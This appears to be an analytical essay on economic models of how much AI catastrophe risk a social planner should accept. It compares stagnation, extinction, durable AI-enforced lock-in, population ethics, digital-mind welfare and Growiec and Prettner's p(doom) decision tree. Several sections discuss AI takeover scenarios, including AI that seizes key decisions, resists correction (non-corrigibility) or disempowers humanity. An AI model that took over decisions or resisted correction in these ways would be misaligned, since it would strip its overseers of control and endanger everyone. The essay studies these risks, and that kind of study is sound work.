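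For more extreme cases, one reply is that doing without AI could also lead to terrible outcomes. Weitzman asks whether his theorem would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of remedies such as nuclear power. Only the difference in probability between the options matters, so if extreme suffering is equally likely with and without AI, it gives no reason to choose either. But to use this reply, the modeller must know roughly what the difference is, and for very unlikely futures may not even know which option makes them more likely.

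Weitzman suggests looking at what limits each danger. Past collisions and asteroid orbits show that a large impact is very unlikely, and he estimates that one is about 10,000 times less likely over two centuries than catastrophic warming. For genetically modified crops, he argues that countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, so an artificial gene is unlikely to overrun wild species. He includes "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes, but in 2009 he felt, based on what he describes as little more than intuition, that none was nearly as critical as climate change. AI-driven suffering has no long record of past cases, and researchers dispute whether anything comparable to natural selection limits it.

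A floor on welfare also blocks the objection. Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky showing that when utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events can't reverse a preference for one option over another. If no future can be worse than −300, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst one lowers expected welfare by at most 0.06 units, compared with the 16.7 that AI adds. But the planner then becomes indifferent to how far suffering goes beyond the floor. A future of ordinary misery and one of unrelenting torture would count the same if both were at −300.

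Some people would ignore probabilities below a certain level. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary and objects to treating a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. Which risks fall below a cutoff also depends on how finely the modeller divides them. A 1% chance of a terrible future could consist of 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million, and a planner who ignored each one would ignore the whole 1%.

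Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every theory has an unwelcome consequence. It must either let tiny chances of enormous stakes outweigh nearly certain benefits, sometimes treat a slight change in probability as more important than an unlimited change in the stakes, or allow circular preferences. A planner who sets a floor at −300 accepts the second consequence, and would prefer a 2% chance of any future below the floor, however much worse, to a 2.1% chance of one exactly at it.

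## Stagnation, delay and the chance of escape

Every terrible future valued so far begins as soon as AI arrives and never ends. A failure does less harm if it starts later or if people can eventually escape it, and how much less depends on the discount rate. The future without AI can also go wrong, although Jones's model assumes it doesn't. The figures below apply Jones's calibration to cases he doesn't consider, with γ at 2 unless stated otherwise.

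### Living standards that never rise

Stagnation at today's living standard is worth 300, and the 40% cutoff for it comes from comparing how far people fall short of the utility ceiling in each future. The shortfall is 50 units under stagnation, 25 with normal growth and 8.3 with successful AI, and (25 − 8.3)/(50 − 8.3) is 40%. For other values of γ and r, the cutoff is

p* = (1 − g0/gA) × r / (r + (γ−1)·g0),

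where g0 and gA are the growth rates without and with AI. It is 80% under log utility and 27% at γ = 3. The value of being alive, which dominates the extinction calculation, drops out of this formula because people are alive in all three futures.

Bostrom and Ord both count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. For Jones's planner, it removes only 25 of the 325 units of discounted utility that people would have without AI, or about 8%. Part of the reason is discounting. At a 2% discount rate, the years after the first hundred, when a stagnant society falls furthest behind, have only 14% of the weight of the whole future. But even if the planner weighted every year equally, the loss would be only a seventh, because flow utility would stay at 6 when it could have approached 7.

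The loss is limited to a seventh because flow utility has a ceiling. That ceiling comes from what Americans pay for safety, which is weak evidence about how good life could become after centuries of progress. Anyone who thinks that most of humanity's potential lies ahead has to reject the ceiling or count something besides each person's flow utility.

The number of people is an obvious candidate. Suppose the population would be ten times as large after a century under either normal growth or successful AI, but not under stagnation. Counting the extra people, success is worth 768, the future without AI 747 and stagnation still 300. The acceptable risk of stagnation falls from 40% to 4.4%, not far above the 2.7% for extinction under the same assumptions. So even at a 2% discount rate, a planner who counts the people who would never be born can find stagnation almost as bad as extinction.

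The level at which progress stops also matters. In this model, if growth of 10% a year lasts just under eight years and then stops for good, the future is as good as the one without AI. If growth stops any later, AI is worth having, even if the halt is certain.

### Failures that start later

If extinction comes after 50 years of fast growth, the future is still worth 213, so the acceptable risk is 13%, compared with 4.9% for immediate extinction. If a permanent state with a flow utility of −6, as bad as today's average life is good, follows the growth instead, the future is worth 103 and the acceptable risk is 7%, compared with 2.6% if that state begins immediately.

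Timing also affects how a modeller should use forecasts, which often give the chance of a catastrophe by some date. If extinction is equally likely to come at any time in the next 75 years, roughly the time left until 2100, the acceptable risk is 9.2%. A modeller who compared a forecast of extinction by 2100 with the 4.9% cutoff would be assuming that any extinction would happen immediately.

In the model, even if success would be followed by certain extinction after 152 years, adopting AI would be as good as never adopting it. Few people would accept that trade on behalf of their descendants. The result follows from the 2% discount rate, which gives the welfare of people living 152 years from now less than a twentieth of the weight of welfare today.

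### The chance of escape

People may also get out of a bad state. If they escape at a constant yearly rate λ, they spend an average of 1/λ years in it. Let u_D be flow utility in the bad state and W_esc the value of the future after escape. Each year brings u_D and a chance λ of exchanging the bad state's value, W_D, for W_esc, so

r·W_D = u_D + λ(W_esc − W_D),

which rearranges to

W_D = (u_D + λ·W_esc) / (r + λ).

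With a flow utility of −6 and no chance of escape, the bad state has a value of −300. A 1% yearly chance of returning to the future without AI, which is worth 325, raises that value to (−6 + 3.25)/0.03, or about −92, and raises the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 3.8%. At an escape rate of 5% a year, the bad state lasts 20 years on average, its value is 146 and the acceptable risk is 8.5%. The value reaches zero when the escape rate λ is about 1.8%, so a planner would prefer a state this bad to extinction if it lasted less than about 54 years on average.

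At a 2% discount rate, a bad state that lasts a thousand years on average gives a cutoff of 2.7%, almost the same as one that lasts forever. A modeller using this rate therefore needs to know whether a regime could survive for a century or two, but not whether it could survive for a million years.

The formula also depends on what we assume happens after escape. A brutal regime might end in a war that kills everyone. If every escape led to extinction, the −6 state with a 1% escape rate would be worth −200 and the acceptable risk would be 3.1%.

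### How durable AI-enabled lock-in could be

Past regimes have ended because rulers died, supporters turned against them, or rivals and new technologies overtook them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robotic police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. If the working systems changed as they learned, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

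MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could also keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model. They think AI could make agreements binding, so a treaty might persist after both sides came to regret it.

Lock-in of this kind need not be complete from the start. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The escape rate could therefore fall over time, in which case a constant λ would overstate the value of the bad state. If people have a 5% yearly chance of escape for the first 20 years and none afterwards, their total chance of escape is 63%, but the −6 state is worth only 36, compared with 146 if the yearly chance stays at 5%.

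Several writers doubt that AI makes authoritarian rule so secure. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that a regime using AI to predict dissent must choose a threshold for acting on the predictions. If the threshold is too low, the regime punishes many harmless people and provokes a backlash, but raising it too far means missing real threats. The article describes China as swinging between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a regime that can detect dissent may still fail to stop it, because it depends on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey.

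Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that today's surveillance tools make a dictatorship permanent, but they have less force against MacAskill's scenario. Robotic police wouldn't have the loyalties that make human enforcers unreliable, and a backlash is less dangerous to a regime that doesn't need its citizens' work or cooperation.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) challenges the scenario more directly by denying that AI systems would stay loyal. It argues that authoritarian states can't threaten autonomous AI systems into compliance and will fail to align them with a regime's values. These states would also face many redundant and disaffected citizens and the booms and busts of the world economy. If this is right, human dictatorships may be easier to end than MacAskill expects. But AI systems that no government can control might take power themselves, in which case escaping the dictator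 would lead to disempowerment.

Lock-in can happen without a ruler. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises MacAskill's earlier book for confusing two processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or decentralised competition might select the values that survive best until values stop changing. Gradual disempowerment through competition between firms and states resembles the second process. There would be nobody to overthrow, so people could escape only by changing the conditions under which everyone competes.

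The most durable regimes might not be the most miserable. MacAskill expects a future dictator to design a population that endorses the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary and might prevent much of the suffering. But he also thinks that people who seize global power are unusually likely to be sadistic. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that a zero escape rate comes with a flow utility of −6, but can't rule it out.

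Nobody has observed an AI-run regime, and past human dictators lacked these tools. The modeller therefore has to consider very different escape rates, and should average the values they produce rather than the rates. If half of lock-ins have a 5% escape rate and half are permanent, the −6 state is worth −77 on average and the acceptable risk is 4.0%. Using the average rate of 2.5% would give a value of 47 and a cutoff of 5.7%, which are both too high because that rate assumes every lock-in can end.

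### A more patient planner

Patience makes Jones's planner more cautious about extinction and other permanent losses. If births offset deaths and the planner's rate of time preference were only 0.1% a year, the effective discount rate would also be 0.1%. The table compares that case with the baseline and with a rate of 1%.

| What failure means | r = 2% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation at today's level | 40% | 27% | 3.8% |
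| Extinction | 4.9% | 3.5% | 0.54% |
| Flow utility of −6 forever | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.29% |
| Flow utility of −6, 1% yearly escape rate | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Flow utility of −6, 5% yearly escape rate | 8.5% | 10.3% | 12.9% |

The permanent failures give lower cutoffs because the losses they cause grow without limit as the discount rate r falls, while the benefit of AI is 16.7 units at a 2% rate and never exceeds 40. At a rate of 0.1%, stagnation is 990 units worse than success and extinction is 6,990 units worse.

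Even at a low discount rate, however, stagnation remains less bad than extinction in the model. The acceptable risk of stagnation is about eight times that of extinction at a 2% discount rate and still about seven times at 0.1%. Making the two similarly bad, as they are in Bostrom's and Ord's categories, would require changing the model's ceiling or population.

The last two rows show how much durability matters to a patient planner. At a 0.1% discount rate, a 1% yearly chance of escape raises the acceptable risk of the −6 state more than tenfold. With a 5% chance, the patient planner accepts more risk than the baseline planner does, because 20 terrible years are a small part of a long future. Whether AI-enabled regimes can last for centuries or indefinitely is disputed, and the answer has little effect on the baseline cutoffs but could determine whether a patient planner accepts the risk.

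### What can go wrong without AI

If living standards would stagnate without AI, W0 is 300 instead of 325. The extinction-only cutoff rises from 4.9% to 12%, because AI offers an escape from stagnation as well as faster growth.

A 5% chance of immediate extinction without AI lowers W0 to 308.75 and raises the cutoff to 9.6%. Each percentage point of extinction risk without AI adds almost a point to the risk the planner will accept from AI. This holds only if AI would remove the non-AI risk. If a pandemic or nuclear war is equally likely to kill everyone with or without AI, it reduces the value of both futures by the same proportion and the cutoff stays at 4.9%.

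Continuing dangers have a similar effect. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year without AI gives a cutoff of 9.6%, about the same as the cutoff for the one-time risk of 5%. The yearly risk also reverses the patient planner's earlier caution. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the cutoff rises from 0.54% to 51% if successful AI would eliminate the yearly risk for good, and to 26% if AI would only halve that risk.

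Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect faster progress to bring some such benefit. In their basic model, yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so moving through dangerous levels more quickly exposes people to them for less time. They imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe. They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, which could reduce the risk even if new technology keeps creating dangers.

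Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument works best when danger comes from remaining at a given level of technology. If the danger comes from taking a new step, such as building the first AI system capable of a takeover, taking it sooner doesn't make it safer, and never taking it would avoid that danger entirely. They also limit their basic result to balanced progress, since speeding up one dangerous technology without its safeguards could raise the total risk. The argument therefore doesn't show that any particular technology reduces risk. Whether AI would eliminate other dangers or add to them must be estimated separately, and for a patient planner that estimate may matter more than anything else in the model.

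Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly risk of natural extinction is below one in 870,000. Even if AI removed all of that risk, the patient planner's cutoff would rise only to about 0.65%.

### Lock-in from enforcing a ban

Doing without AI permanently might require a worldwide ban, and enforcing one could create lock-in of its own. An authority that can stop every country from building advanced AI may be able to stop them from doing other things too. Forethought's essay warns that the world could start by committing only to minimal shared norms and end up with much more extensive lock-in. Temporary powers such as widespread surveillance, meant to prevent catastrophes, could also help their holders stay in charge.

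If a ban has a 1% chance of producing a permanent state worth −300, W0 falls to 318.75 and the extinction-only cutoff rises from 4.9% to 6.7%. A 5% chance would raise the cutoff to 14%. These figures assume that successful AI brings no such risk. But AI could give a future tyrant far better tools than an inspection agency would have, so the risk of tyranny could easily be greater with AI. Counting that risk both with and without AI could lower the cutoff instead.

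A ban enforced by inspecting a limited number of large data centres would require much less power over ordinary people than one that had to prevent anyone from running AI at home. A ban that lasts for decades might have to expand from data centres to homes as computing gets cheaper. Existing AI already helps governments monitor people, so a ban on more advanced systems wouldn't by itself prevent authoritarian lock-in.

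### Waiting and irreversible damage

Jones notes that society could also wait until AI is safer, instead of adopting it now or never. At the baseline discount rate, a ten-year delay loses 5.5 units if AI then succeeds. A planner who faces a 4% extinction risk today would adopt AI if the only alternative were a permanent ban, but would prefer to wait ten years if that lowered the risk to 2.9%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, reducing the risk from 0.4% to 0.3% is enough to justify the wait.

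Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly society should adopt a technology when it can learn about the danger over time. Each sector of their economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There may or may not be a disaster in which the new technology proves harmful, and nobody knows in advance. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. A sector should therefore adopt the new technology only when

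yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × discounted loss if stuck.

The planner becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their updating rule lowers the probability to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and about 3% after 40. Adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later.

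Their example uses a 4% discount rate and 2% annual growth with the old technology. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and after a disaster, half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if growth with the new technology is 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it is 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it does if it goes wrong exceeds what it produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a short delay sacrifices proportionately less. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

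The chance of being stuck is easy to add to Jones's model. Suppose half of failures lead to the permanent −6 state, and after the rest society immediately returns to the future without AI. The average failure is then worth 12.5, and the acceptable risk is 5.1%, up from 2.6% if failure is always permanent. Keeping older systems in working order could therefore be valuable even if it did nothing to prevent AI from failing.

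Acemoglu and Lensman's timetable depends on assumptions that may not fit the worst AI risks. They value each extra unit of output equally, so their model has no utility ceiling, and they note that Jones's results show how much risk aversion matters. They also assume that damage is confined to the sectors that have adopted the technology. That is reasonable for harm to schools or cyberattacks on factories, but an AI system capable of taking over the world could do so from a single sector.

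Their planner also learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely people use the technology. If people can discover the danger only by using AI, they learn less by waiting, and it could be better to try AI early in a few sectors where they can still switch back.

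## Deciding whose welfare counts

Extinction is worth zero no matter how many people might otherwise have lived, but the value of a future with survivors can depend on how many there are. Most of the cutoffs so far assume that every surviving world has today's population. If the terrible future worth −300 instead has ten times as many people, all equally miserable, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare values it at −3,000, and the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.5%. The value stays at −300 and the acceptable risk at 2.6% for a planner who cares about average welfare.

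These planners disagree about population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. On person-affecting views, a future's value depends on how good it is for particular people, and the simplest versions count only people alive now.

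The table applies the four views to Jones's calibration at γ = 2, with today's population in both the successful future and the future without AI. The critical level is 5 units a year, the flow utility of someone with half of today's consumption. "No limit" means that even certain failure would be at least as good as doing without AI.

| What failure means | Total | Average | Critical level | Only people alive now |
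|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4.9% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| AI kills nine-tenths of people and the rest live at twice today's consumption | 5.4% | No limit | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| Ten times today's population, at half of today's consumption | No limit | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Ten times today's population, at −6 a year | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

### Total, average and critical-level views

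On the total view, the crowded but poor future is worth 2,500, far more than success. Even a much smaller population would remove the limit on risk. If disempowered people live on half of today's consumption but are 30% more numerous than people today, their future is worth as much as the one without AI. This is a mild case of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A planner who takes the total view therefore needs to forecast both how many disempowered people there would be and how well they would live.

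The average view avoids that conclusion but has others that seem at least as bad. On this view, AI could kill nine-tenths of humanity and still leave a future as good as the one without AI, provided the survivors consumed twice as much as people do today. Adding miserable people can also count as an improvement. If the people living at −6 a year were joined by nine times as many at −5, the average would rise to −5.1 and the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 2.8%. Such results may help explain why, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes, philosophers often discuss average utilitarianism but rarely endorse it.

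The value of longer lives also depends on whether the planner counts total or average welfare. Growiec and Prettner use one parameter to move between the two views. On the average view, population growth no longer lowers the planner's discount rate, so halving mortality increases the population each year without raising average welfare. If births and deaths balance without AI, the 29.0% cutoff that Jones finds with halved mortality falls back to 4.9%.

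That result depends on averaging over the people alive in each year. A planner who averaged over whole lives would count a longer life as a better one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* credits the philosopher Thomas Hurka with identifying choices that generate at least twelve versions of the average view, so modellers have to say which one they are using.

A critical level deducts the same amount from every future with the same population, so comparisons between those futures don't change, but it deducts nothing from extinction, which has no population. With a critical level of 5, the value of success falls from 341.7 to 91.7, so extinction is a smaller loss and the acceptable extinction risk rises to 18.2%. Life at half of today's consumption is then exactly as bad as extinction, and life at a quarter is worse, even though its flow utility of 3 is well above the zero point.

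This calculation undervalues the remaining years of people already alive. Critical-level views usually apply the deduction to the creation of new people, so an existing person's remaining years keep their full value. If births replace deaths at 1% a year, people not yet born account for a third of all discounted years of life. Applying the deduction only to them gives an extinction cutoff of 6.5%, and life at a quarter of today's consumption is again better than extinction.

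### Counting only people alive today

A planner who counts only people alive today doesn't subtract births from the discount rate, and neither does the selfish individual in Growiec and Prettner's model. The table's last column uses 4% as a rough proxy for this rate, adding 1.5% for impatience to a 2.5% death rate (an average of 40 remaining years). The resulting cutoffs, 5.7% for extinction and 3.0% for the −6 state, are only slightly above the baseline.

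Longer lives make a much larger difference. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the life expectancy of people alive today with and without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it, reasoning that medicine could keep everyone's death rate near that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%.

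Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, plausibly 100%, because some or all people might survive it. The arithmetic works if survivors also get the longer lives. Even if misaligned AI killed everyone in 97% of cases, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years would give people an expected 42 years, slightly more than they have left now.

But Bostrom gives every year of life a positive quality weight, so survival can never be worse than death in his model. The same medicine that makes success so valuable could also prolong misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as today's is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. If that life were ten times as bad, the limit would be 8.8%.

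Jones's model gives a similar pattern with these death rates, a 1.5% rate of impatience and 10% growth. The acceptable risk is 64% if failure means extinction. If failure means the −6 state, the acceptable risk is 47% when people there die at today's rate and 34% when they live as long as they would have after success.

Readers raised this omission in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep many others in inescapable servitude. Another replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do everything better, although sadistic mistreatment would still be possible. That reply is a reason to lower the probability of servitude, but it doesn't affect how bad servitude would be. Another commenter suggested that Bostrom left out extreme suffering because he restricts the paper to ordinary considerations.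 Someone answered that fates worse than death happen every day.

The same discussion included a comparison between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Both have the same effect on the average life expectancy of people alive today, but the survivors in the second case could have descendants, so anyone who gives future generations even a little weight has a reason to prefer the second case. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

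The planner in Jones's model counts future generations but still treats the two cases as equally bad, because births in the model are proportional to population. A population that loses 97% of its members therefore stays 97% smaller than it would have been. If survivors could rebuild their numbers, extinction would be worse on a total view.

People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation ignores people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said his approach might be one component of a more plausible view. Including these wishes would let a planner count the disempowerment of later generations as a loss to people alive now.

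Some person-affecting views hold that creating happy people does no good but creating miserable people does harm. A planner with this view ignores future beneficiaries of AI but counts all its future victims. If the benefits to people alive now are discounted at 4% and the crowded terrible future is still worth −3,000, the acceptable risk is 0.3%, compared with 3.0% when future victims don't count.

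Even among people alive today, the calibration describes only an average American. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. At γ = 2 and the baseline discount rate, someone with half of average American consumption has an extinction cutoff of 10%. Their cutoff for staying at that level forever is 40%, compared with 18.2% for an average American, who would lose half of their consumption.

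### Letting AI change population growth

Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but the blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, argues that technology capable of doubling lifespans could surely change birth rates too. The post lets AI change population growth directly and tries several ways of valuing a larger population. With population growth of 1% without AI and 2% with it, the acceptable extinction risks are:

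| How population enters | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model | 30% |
| Total welfare, with AI raising population growth | 52% |
| Welfare multiplied by the logarithm of population | 36% |
| More strongly diminishing returns to population | 8% |

On the total view, the acceptable risk reaches 100% when population growth with AI equals the planner's rate of time preference, because the value of success then becomes infinite. harsimony describes the required chance of survival at 2% population growth as "basically zero", which seems to contradict the 52% in the table. The rate of time preference may explain the difference, since a rate of 2% gives an acceptable risk of 100% and a rate of 3% gives about 53%.

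The 8% cutoff barely reflects population growth. harsimony found that when the calculation starts from today's population, returns diminish so strongly that additional people add almost no value, and the cutoff stays flat as the population grows. The 8% is close to the 7.1% that Jones gets from infinite consumption alone.

The logarithm has a different problem: its result depends on the unit used to count people. With a time preference of 3% and infinite consumption, setting today's population to 1 gives a cutoff of 53%, while counting 8 billion people individually gives 10%. The acceptable risk shouldn't depend on that choice. The range from 8% to 52% therefore shows that population can matter a great deal, but the lower figures are poor estimates of how much caution is appropriate.

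harsimony considers only extinction, but population growth also changes the value of futures with survivors. If the population grows by 1% a year only in the terrible future, its value doubles to −600 and the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 1.8%. If the population also grows at that rate after success, the acceptable risk rises to 28%. A modeller who lets AI change population growth in one of these futures therefore needs to consider whether it would do so in the other.

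### Counting the welfare of AI systems

Population could grow much faster if it included AI systems. harsimony raises the possibility that they are moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. In a LessWrong discussion of Jones's work, *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, a reader asks whether digital humans count. The reader also doubts that extra wealth would lose value as quickly for beings that can modify and copy themselves as it does for people. If it lost value more slowly, Jones's utility ceiling might not apply to them.

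Suppose AI systems have total welfare S on Jones's scale, and that they fare equally well whether humans flourish or go extinct. S is then part of the value of both success and extinction, but not of the future without AI. The acceptable risk of human extinction becomes

p* = (WA + S − W0) / WA = (16.7 + S) / 341.7.

The acceptable risk is 19.5% if S is 50 and 100% if S is 325. An AI system that lived forever, and as well as an average person does today, would be worth 300 by itself. With slightly more than one such system per person, this planner would therefore go ahead even if human extinction were certain.

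Suffering has the opposite effect. If S is −16.7, it cancels the whole benefit of AI, so the planner would refuse AI even if it posed no danger to people. For every 18 people, one digital mind living at −6 a year would be enough to do this, yet the same future would count as a success in a model that includes only human welfare.

AI systems might instead fare very differently depending on how the transition goes. A disempowered humanity worth 150 could share the world with flourishing AI successors worth 175, making the whole future as good as the one without AI. Or humans could go extinct and leave behind ten suffering digital minds for every person alive today. If each mind's welfare were −6 a year, extinction would be worth −3,000 instead of zero. The acceptable risk would then be 0.5%, assuming successful AI created no digital minds.

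The choice of population view still matters here. If the planner judges outcomes by average welfare, a large number of digital minds could make human welfare almost irrelevant to the result. A planner who counts only beings alive now would ignore future AI systems, whether they flourish or suffer.

The case for counting AI systems is that suffering seems bad because of how it feels to the one who suffers, whatever that being is made of. Uncertainty about whether AI systems can have experiences doesn't justify ignoring them. If there is only a 10% chance that they can, the expected loss cancels the benefit of AI when there is one suffering system for every 1.8 people. Software is easy to copy, so there could be far more systems than that.

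The case for a human-only welfare function is partly practical. What Americans pay for safety can't be used to measure how good or bad a year is for an AI system. It is also unclear whether a thousand identical copies of a program are a thousand beings or one. Bostrom leaves the moral status of digital minds out of his calculation because it is hard to analyse, though he considers such questions relevant and important.

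Many people would also reject counting AI systems equally on moral grounds, because it might require a planner to replace humanity with minds designed to be happy. They might also argue that a decision that puts everyone's life at risk should serve the people who bear the risk. That is a reason to protect people from being sacrificed for the benefit of AI systems, but a weaker reason to ignore suffering that people would cause by creating those systems.

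The practical difficulties make it sensible to calculate a human-only cutoff, but they don't show that the welfare of AI systems is zero. A modeller can also calculate how much AI welfare it would take to change the decision. For example, a planner facing a 10% risk of human extinction would refuse AI under the human-only cutoff of 4.9%, but would accept it if S were at least 17.5, or about one flourishing AI system for every 17 people.

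## Checking a published model: Growiec and Prettner

The general formula is also useful for checking what other people's models assume. *The Economics of p(doom)* is a good test case because Growiec and Prettner describe more ways for AI to go wrong than Jones does, count permanent disempowerment as doom, and reach much more cautious results. They released the paper in March 2025 and revised it in April 2026. Growiec lists the published version, in the journal *Economic Modelling*, on his web page *AI Doom*.

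In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the planner refuses AI if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28%. The limit is so low mainly because of one number that the paper never states. The recalculations below are illustrations that use the paper's formulas, and the paper doesn't report them.

### The decision tree and the failure modes

The tree starts with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives within some chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, then with probability p2 it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p3. If its goals are good at first, then with probability p4 it is non-corrigible, meaning that it won't correct them when circumstances change or new information shows that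 they were flawed.

There are therefore two routes to doom:

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1−p3)p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is 12.5% from AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25% from AI that goes wrong later, or about 19% in total.

Growiec and Prettner point out that similar values of p(doom) can accompany very different prospects. In another of their illustrations, transformative AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, while p3 and p4 are both 10%. The chance of doom is then 15%, and the chance of "cornucopia", in which a well-aligned and corrigible AI brings explosive growth, is 65%. When all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of cornucopia is 6%.

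They describe five failure modes:

- The AI doesn't care about people at all and diverts the energy and materials they need to something else, such as making paperclips.
- Its goal is too narrow. It produces some of what people consume but leaves out something essential, such as fresh water or breathable air. People may survive until the AI discovers how to provide the one without the other.
- Its goal is too wide and includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug or a bacterium that is useful for producing energy.
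- Growth has side effects that the AI doesn't correct, so the yearly risk of extinction rises. These include pollution, the risk of a catastrophic war, and the loss of human agency and purpose.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it, and they have to rebuild with whatever technology they can still operate.

### What the planner accepts and would pay

Flow utility in the paper is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), where C is consumption. This is zero when C is 1, so the unit in which the modeller measures consumption determines the zero point. In the baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and consumption grows by 30% a year after a successful AI takeover and by 1.75% without one. The planner then accepts:

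- a chance of immediate extinction of up to 0.28%
- certain extinction, if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover
- a chance of up to 1.2% that the AI is non-corrigible and causes extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction
- no risk that rises every year with the logarithm of consumption.

The last result is slightly overstated. The tolerable risk in that case is above zero but too small for the paper's numerical method to detect. Solving the equation gives a yearly risk that starts at about 0.004% and slowly rises. In a version of the model where the yearly risk levels off, the planner accepts a long-run risk of up to 0.009% a year.

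The 0.28% in the paper's table and discussion section is correct, but the text beside the table misprints it as 0.0028%. The table also lists 0.17% in two neighbouring rows, although the formula gives 0.11% for one of them. Growiec and Prettner claim that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk. That is true under log utility, but at γ = 1.5 the limit falls from 0.28% to 0.08% when the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, which agrees with Jones's finding that patience makes the planner more cautious.

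The 0.28% is a limit on p3, the chance of misalignment once AI has taken over, but the discussion presents it as a limit on p(doom). The two differ unless takeover is certain. If p1 and p2 are both 50%, a p3 of 0.28% contributes only 0.07% to p(doom). Someone who compares a forecast of doom this century with the 0.28% limit is therefore comparing an unconditional probability with a conditional one.

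Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would permanently give up to replace risky AI with cornucopia. They report detailed results only for log utility, because at higher values of γ the planner would give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build the AI.

| Risk that the payment removes | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
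| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later if people survive | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1% chance 50 years later | 25% |

For the United States, 92% of consumption is about $17.3 trillion a year, or 64% of GDP. The printed formula for these results subtracts welfare under risky AI from welfare without a takeover, but it gives the reported numbers only with welfare in cornucopia in place of welfare without a takeover.

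These shares are less extreme than they look, because people pay them out of an economy that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of their consumption is back at today's level after seven years. The shares measure what removing the whole risk would be worth. They don't show how much to spend, which in Jones's spending model also depends on how much risk the money can remove.

### Doom is wider in the definition than in the equations

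The paper groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, so every misaligned takeover is worth zero from the start, and delayed failures are worth zero once they happen. Similarly, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) describes the technology as a filter beyond which civilisation will either greatly accelerate its growth or vanish.

The model can also count disempowerment as success. Growiec and Prettner include gradual disempowerment, loss of purpose and suffering under AI rule among the side effects of growth, but in the equations these harms only raise the yearly risk of extinction. Until extinction, people receive the full utility of consumption that grows by 30% a year. The model therefore assigns no value to a population that lost control to a misaligned AI at the takeover, but values a population that lost control gradually as much per year as a flourishing one.

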